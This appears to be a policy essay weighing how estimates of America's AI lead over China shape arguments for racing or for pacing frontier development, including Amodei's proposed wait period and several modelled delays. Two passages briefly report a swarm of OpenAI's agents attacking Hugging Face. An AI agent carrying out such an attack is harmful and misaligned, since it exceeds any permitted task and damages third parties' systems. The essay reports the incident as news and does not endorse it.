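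Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a time before it releases them. Restraint becomes harder to sustain because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Transparency helps in this model because firms hold back only if they can see and respond to a rival's move. Whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's position therefore depends on whether they can still react to what they learn.

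All these models assume that people calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how 338 people played. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more immediately. Unsafe moves increased a player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

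The predictions Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also chose unsafe moves more often than those who were ahead.

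The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and it applied when both players had just made safe moves. For players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The effect of the opponent's last move was much more consistent. Players could see that move, so the experiment tested how people react to a rival's real behaviour rather than to a mistaken report of it.

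## How claims about the lead are used to argue for racing or slowing down

American officials and company leaders have argued for faster AI development on the grounds that China is ahead, that China is close behind, or that the United States is far ahead and should stay there. Each argument depends on one of these claims, but together the claims cover every possible gap, so no measurement could count against all three. The lead also matters to people who want to slow down, because a country that is ahead may have time to spare.

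### Three reasons to race

In 2017 Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, one official later concluded the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan said more bluntly that China had already won. As far as anyone has measured, the United States was ahead both times.

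The claim that China is close has been more common. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said DeepSeek's R1 showed that the race was "very competitive" and that President Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had revoked it on the day R1 came out, so Sacks was using the model to defend a decision already made. *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI.

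In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued for securing an American win. It put American models "at least several months ahead" and said that tighter export controls and less copying by Chinese companies might make it possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". The company was confident because of chips, where the American advantage is much larger. Feith (2026) made a similar case to the Senate Banking Committee in June, testifying that computing power was likely to be decisive and that China's best chips were falling further behind. Asked in September whether the industry should slow down, Trump gave no estimate of the lead but said the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026).

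It is hard to say what evidence about the gap would change these conclusions. Proof that the United States was ahead would refute Chaillan's premise, but he could then argue that China was catching up. A wide enough lead should weaken the claim that China is close, though none of these speakers said how wide it would have to be.

The argument for export controls has a similar problem, because it can explain both a wide lead and a narrow one. Anthropic treats America's lead as evidence that the controls work, and the narrowness of the lead as evidence that Chinese companies are getting round them. Both may be true, and federal prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing restricted chips to China. But testing the argument requires evidence other than the size of the lead, such as a count of the restricted chips each Chinese laboratory can use.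 Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If a Chinese laboratory caught up using few restricted chips, and without copying, that would be good evidence against this claim.

### Spending a lead on safety

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development while keeping the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. An incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face also alarmed him. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now, he wrote, even "an extra year or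 two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. The second needed government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

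On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he proposed a law to limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI. A company with a new, significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

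A wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than most estimates of China's lag, but it would apply again to each much stronger model, so its length is a poor guide to the total delay. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has modelled the effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal. In this model, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both figures are the middle of a wide range.

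The table subtracts these delays from several estimates of the gap. It assumes that Chinese companies don't slow down at all and that the gap would otherwise stay the same.

| Estimated American lead | Left after a 2-month delay | Left after a 3.5–5-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| A few weeks (Fedasiuk, July 2026) | Little or none | None |
| 4–6 months (broadest measures, July 2026) | 2–4 months | From 2.5 months ahead to 1 month behind |
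| 7 months (Epoch AI's average since 2023) | 5 months | 2–3.5 months |
| 9 months (highest estimate, November 2026) | 7 months | 4–5.5 months |

EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that Moonshot's latest model had matched an American model within 93 days, just longer than Amodei's longest initial wait. But the same model was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on Artificial Analysis's index, so 93 days is not the gap to the frontier, and the figure is less worrying than it looks.

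The table probably overstates how much of its lead the United States would lose by waiting, because Chinese companies would slow down too. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that Chinese laboratories would have less to copy or steal if American models were less capable. Nobody has measured how much an American delay would slow Chinese companies in this way. Even without this effect, on most estimates the United States could wait as long as proposed and keep its lead, at least until AI research is fully automated.

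It could not take Amodei's "extra year or two" on any of them. In May, Anthropic hoped to lock in a lead of about that length, so his position is consistent if export controls widen the lead first. But Anthropic was describing a lead in 2028, and Amodei wants to start slowing down now.

Lifland thinks the shortage of time is much worse, because making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety research will take.

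Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts less weight on the lead in months. He estimates that the United States has nine times China's computing power for AI, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Because extra computers don't speed up research in proportion, he thinks the American laboratory would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models. At that rate, if it let a five-month lead disappear, it could rebuild the lead in about five and a half months.

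He adds that slowing down may lose little time if it prevents accidents, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Slowing down would also give laboratories time to improve their security. He argues that without better security the lead can't be relied on anyway, since China could steal much of it overnight.

Parrack's argument depends on export controls continuing to work. American companies have also had far more computing power for years without pulling steadily further ahead. Parrack expects their computing advantage to matter more as AI does more of the research, and he may be right, but estimates of the gap are still too rough to show it.

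### The replies to Amodei

Trump replied that slowing down would throw away the lead. The day after his remarks about winning, he wrote on social media that China was the only country that would welcome a campaign against AI and data centres, according to the South Korean news site inews24 (2026). Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. This objection is strongest if the gap is only a few weeks. If the gap is nine months, Trump and Leavy would need to explain why the United States could not give up two months of it.

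Sacks, who still advises Trump, objected on different grounds. In September, Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reported that Sacks had told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return. He thought product liability should discipline AI companies, and he opposed having the government approve models. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes him saying "this is becoming a panic". In December, Axios reported that he had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

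None of this depends on who is ahead, since a rule that protects established companies does so however large the lead is. It also conflicts with Sacks's warning in July against regulation, when he said Kimi K3 showed "how you lose the AI race". If the race were so close that the United States could not risk a delay required by law, a voluntary delay of the same length would be just as risky. He seems to object to the regulation itself and to use China as a supporting argument.

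Voluntary restraint is hard to rely on because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its American rivals, and liability mostly applies after the harm. Anthropic has partly met Sacks's challenge. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These steps are small. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks. The six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime.

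Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", which is a little too strong. Lifland supported the mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators, and thought the wait should be longer. The administration had also moved closer to Amodei's position on some points. By his account, a White House accord called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and the United States and China had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

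### Whether the best model is the prize

Other critics think both sides are wrong to focus on who has the best model. Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue in a Stimson Center article, *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, that a country gains more from using AI throughout its economy than from having a slightly better model. They cite China's factories, which use more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, and a survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. They recommend safety testing, openness and protection for workers, because people who distrust AI will resist using it. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* similarly argues for teaching the public to use AI, and says that OpenAI's models beating Chinese ones on benchmarks will not be enough for the United States to win.

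Klaassen and McDonald have stronger evidence on robots than on recent AI. Factories used robots long before language models existed, and the pair say that only 40% of American and European firms have integrated AI but give no matching figure for China. They still argue for racing, but over deployment instead of over who has the best model, saying that China "may already be years ahead" and that the West must "catch up". Their main recommendations would be sensible whichever country had the better model, and both countries can gain from wider use of AI.

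The other criticism is that companies promoted the idea of a race because they stood to gain from it. Transformer describes a decade in which companies cited competition with China to argue for contracts and against regulation. The China specialist Samm Sacks described the method as "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice to the government on its 2025 AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its case for looser copyright rules.

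Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported some of the think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's policy towards China. But the article criticises that policy too, and much of its evidence is public statements that anyone can check.

Companies' interests explain why they used the argument, but don't prove it false. Companies with opposite interests have used it to support opposite policies, so agreeing that there is a race does little to determine which policy is right. Anthropic says export controls are how America stays ahead, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

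Transformer's stronger point is that the Chinese government may not be running the race Americans describe. The government's main AI programme aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. But companies can compete to build the best model without orders from the state, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. China's 2017 plan also aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030.

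The best reply to both criticisms concerns military uses of AI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for offence as well as defence. Anthropic argues that within weeks a government could start using a model's new skill in targeting or finding software flaws. A small team can attack networks with a capable model even if its country's factories and hospitals never adopt it. Klaassen and McDonald accept that small technical advantages may be decisive in some military fields.

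A small overall gap can also hide a large gap in a particular field, as Kimi K3's weakness at computer attacks showed in July. This supports the claim that a lead can matter to security, but it falls far short of showing that the leader would dominate. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He asks how a marginal advantage in models would outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics, and how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. Neither Amodei's critics nor his supporters have answered the second question well. The Soviet Union was also a real rival, but the United States built missiles in response to a Soviet lead that did not exist.

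### What people wanted after Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day people were citing it as proof of different American mistakes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows “how you lose the AI race”* that Sacks warned about regulation and the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, wanted Congress to investigate, and questioned why American companies were spending a trillion dollars when China spent so much less.

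Axios reported on 20 July that K3 had revived efforts within the administration to impose de facto bans on Chinese models, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Two days later, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) listed the choices: how tightly to control access to American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to sell more American AI abroad. Ryan Fedasiuk, who wrote in his report that China had caught up, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

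On 23 July a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and copying American models, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026). UK AISI and CAISI published their tests of Kimi K3's hacking skills the same day. Their main finding was in a headline the next day, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

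These results should have calmed people who wanted action because China had drawn level. The pressure continued, but partly for a different reason. On 24 July Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026) described American models as "more powerful, but pricier", and said Trump had to respond because many companies preferred the Chinese ones. On 28 July *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that Silicon Valley was still arguing about a ban, and a commentary, *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), called restrictions still "very possible".

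Five days is a short time to change a policy, and the people quoted before and after the tests were mostly different. But many of the requests never depended on the size of the gap. Khosla's views on immigration did not rest on K3's hacking ability. The administration had tried to restrict Chinese models before K3 existed, and Sacks had used R1 to argue against regulation eighteen months earlier.

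The tests did bear on one reason for a ban, the fear that a free model would help attackers, but the results gave some support to both sides. K3 was far behind the best American models but better than any earlier open-weight model. The commentary argued that a ban would achieve little because attackers elsewhere could still download the model. It also said that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

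### What a six-month error would change

Estimates of how far China is behind ranged from a few weeks to nine months between July and November, so an error of six months is quite possible. The table shows what happens to each argument if people believe China is five months behind and are wrong by six months in either direction.

| Argument | China is really 1 month ahead | China is really 11 months behind |
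|---|---|---|
| China is close, so speed up | Becomes an argument for catching up | Weak, unless 11 months is close |
| The lead can pay for a 60–90-day wait | Fails | Holds comfortably |
| The lead can pay for an extra year or two | Fails | Falls just short of one year |
| Safety needs many years, so seek a deal with China | Still needed, but harder to get | Still needed |
| More computing power lets America recover lost ground | Depends on chips and security | Depends on chips and security |
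| Use liability instead of government approval | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Adoption matters more than the best model | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Proposals to use the lead to slow down depend most on an accurate estimate of it. They are also the easiest to test, because Amodei and Lifland say roughly how much time they want. Almost no error in the estimate would undermine the argument for speeding up, because its supporters have never said how large a lead would be enough for them to stop. Anyone who uses this argument to justify a policy should state that number in advance.

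If Lifland is right about how many years a slowdown would require, a deal with China is needed at either gap, but the size of the gap could affect the deal's terms. Anthropic thinks talks on safety go best when the United States has a large lead. A government that believed this could reasonably want to widen its lead before negotiating, but China might speed up in response, and the time spent widening the lead could not be used for the slowdown.
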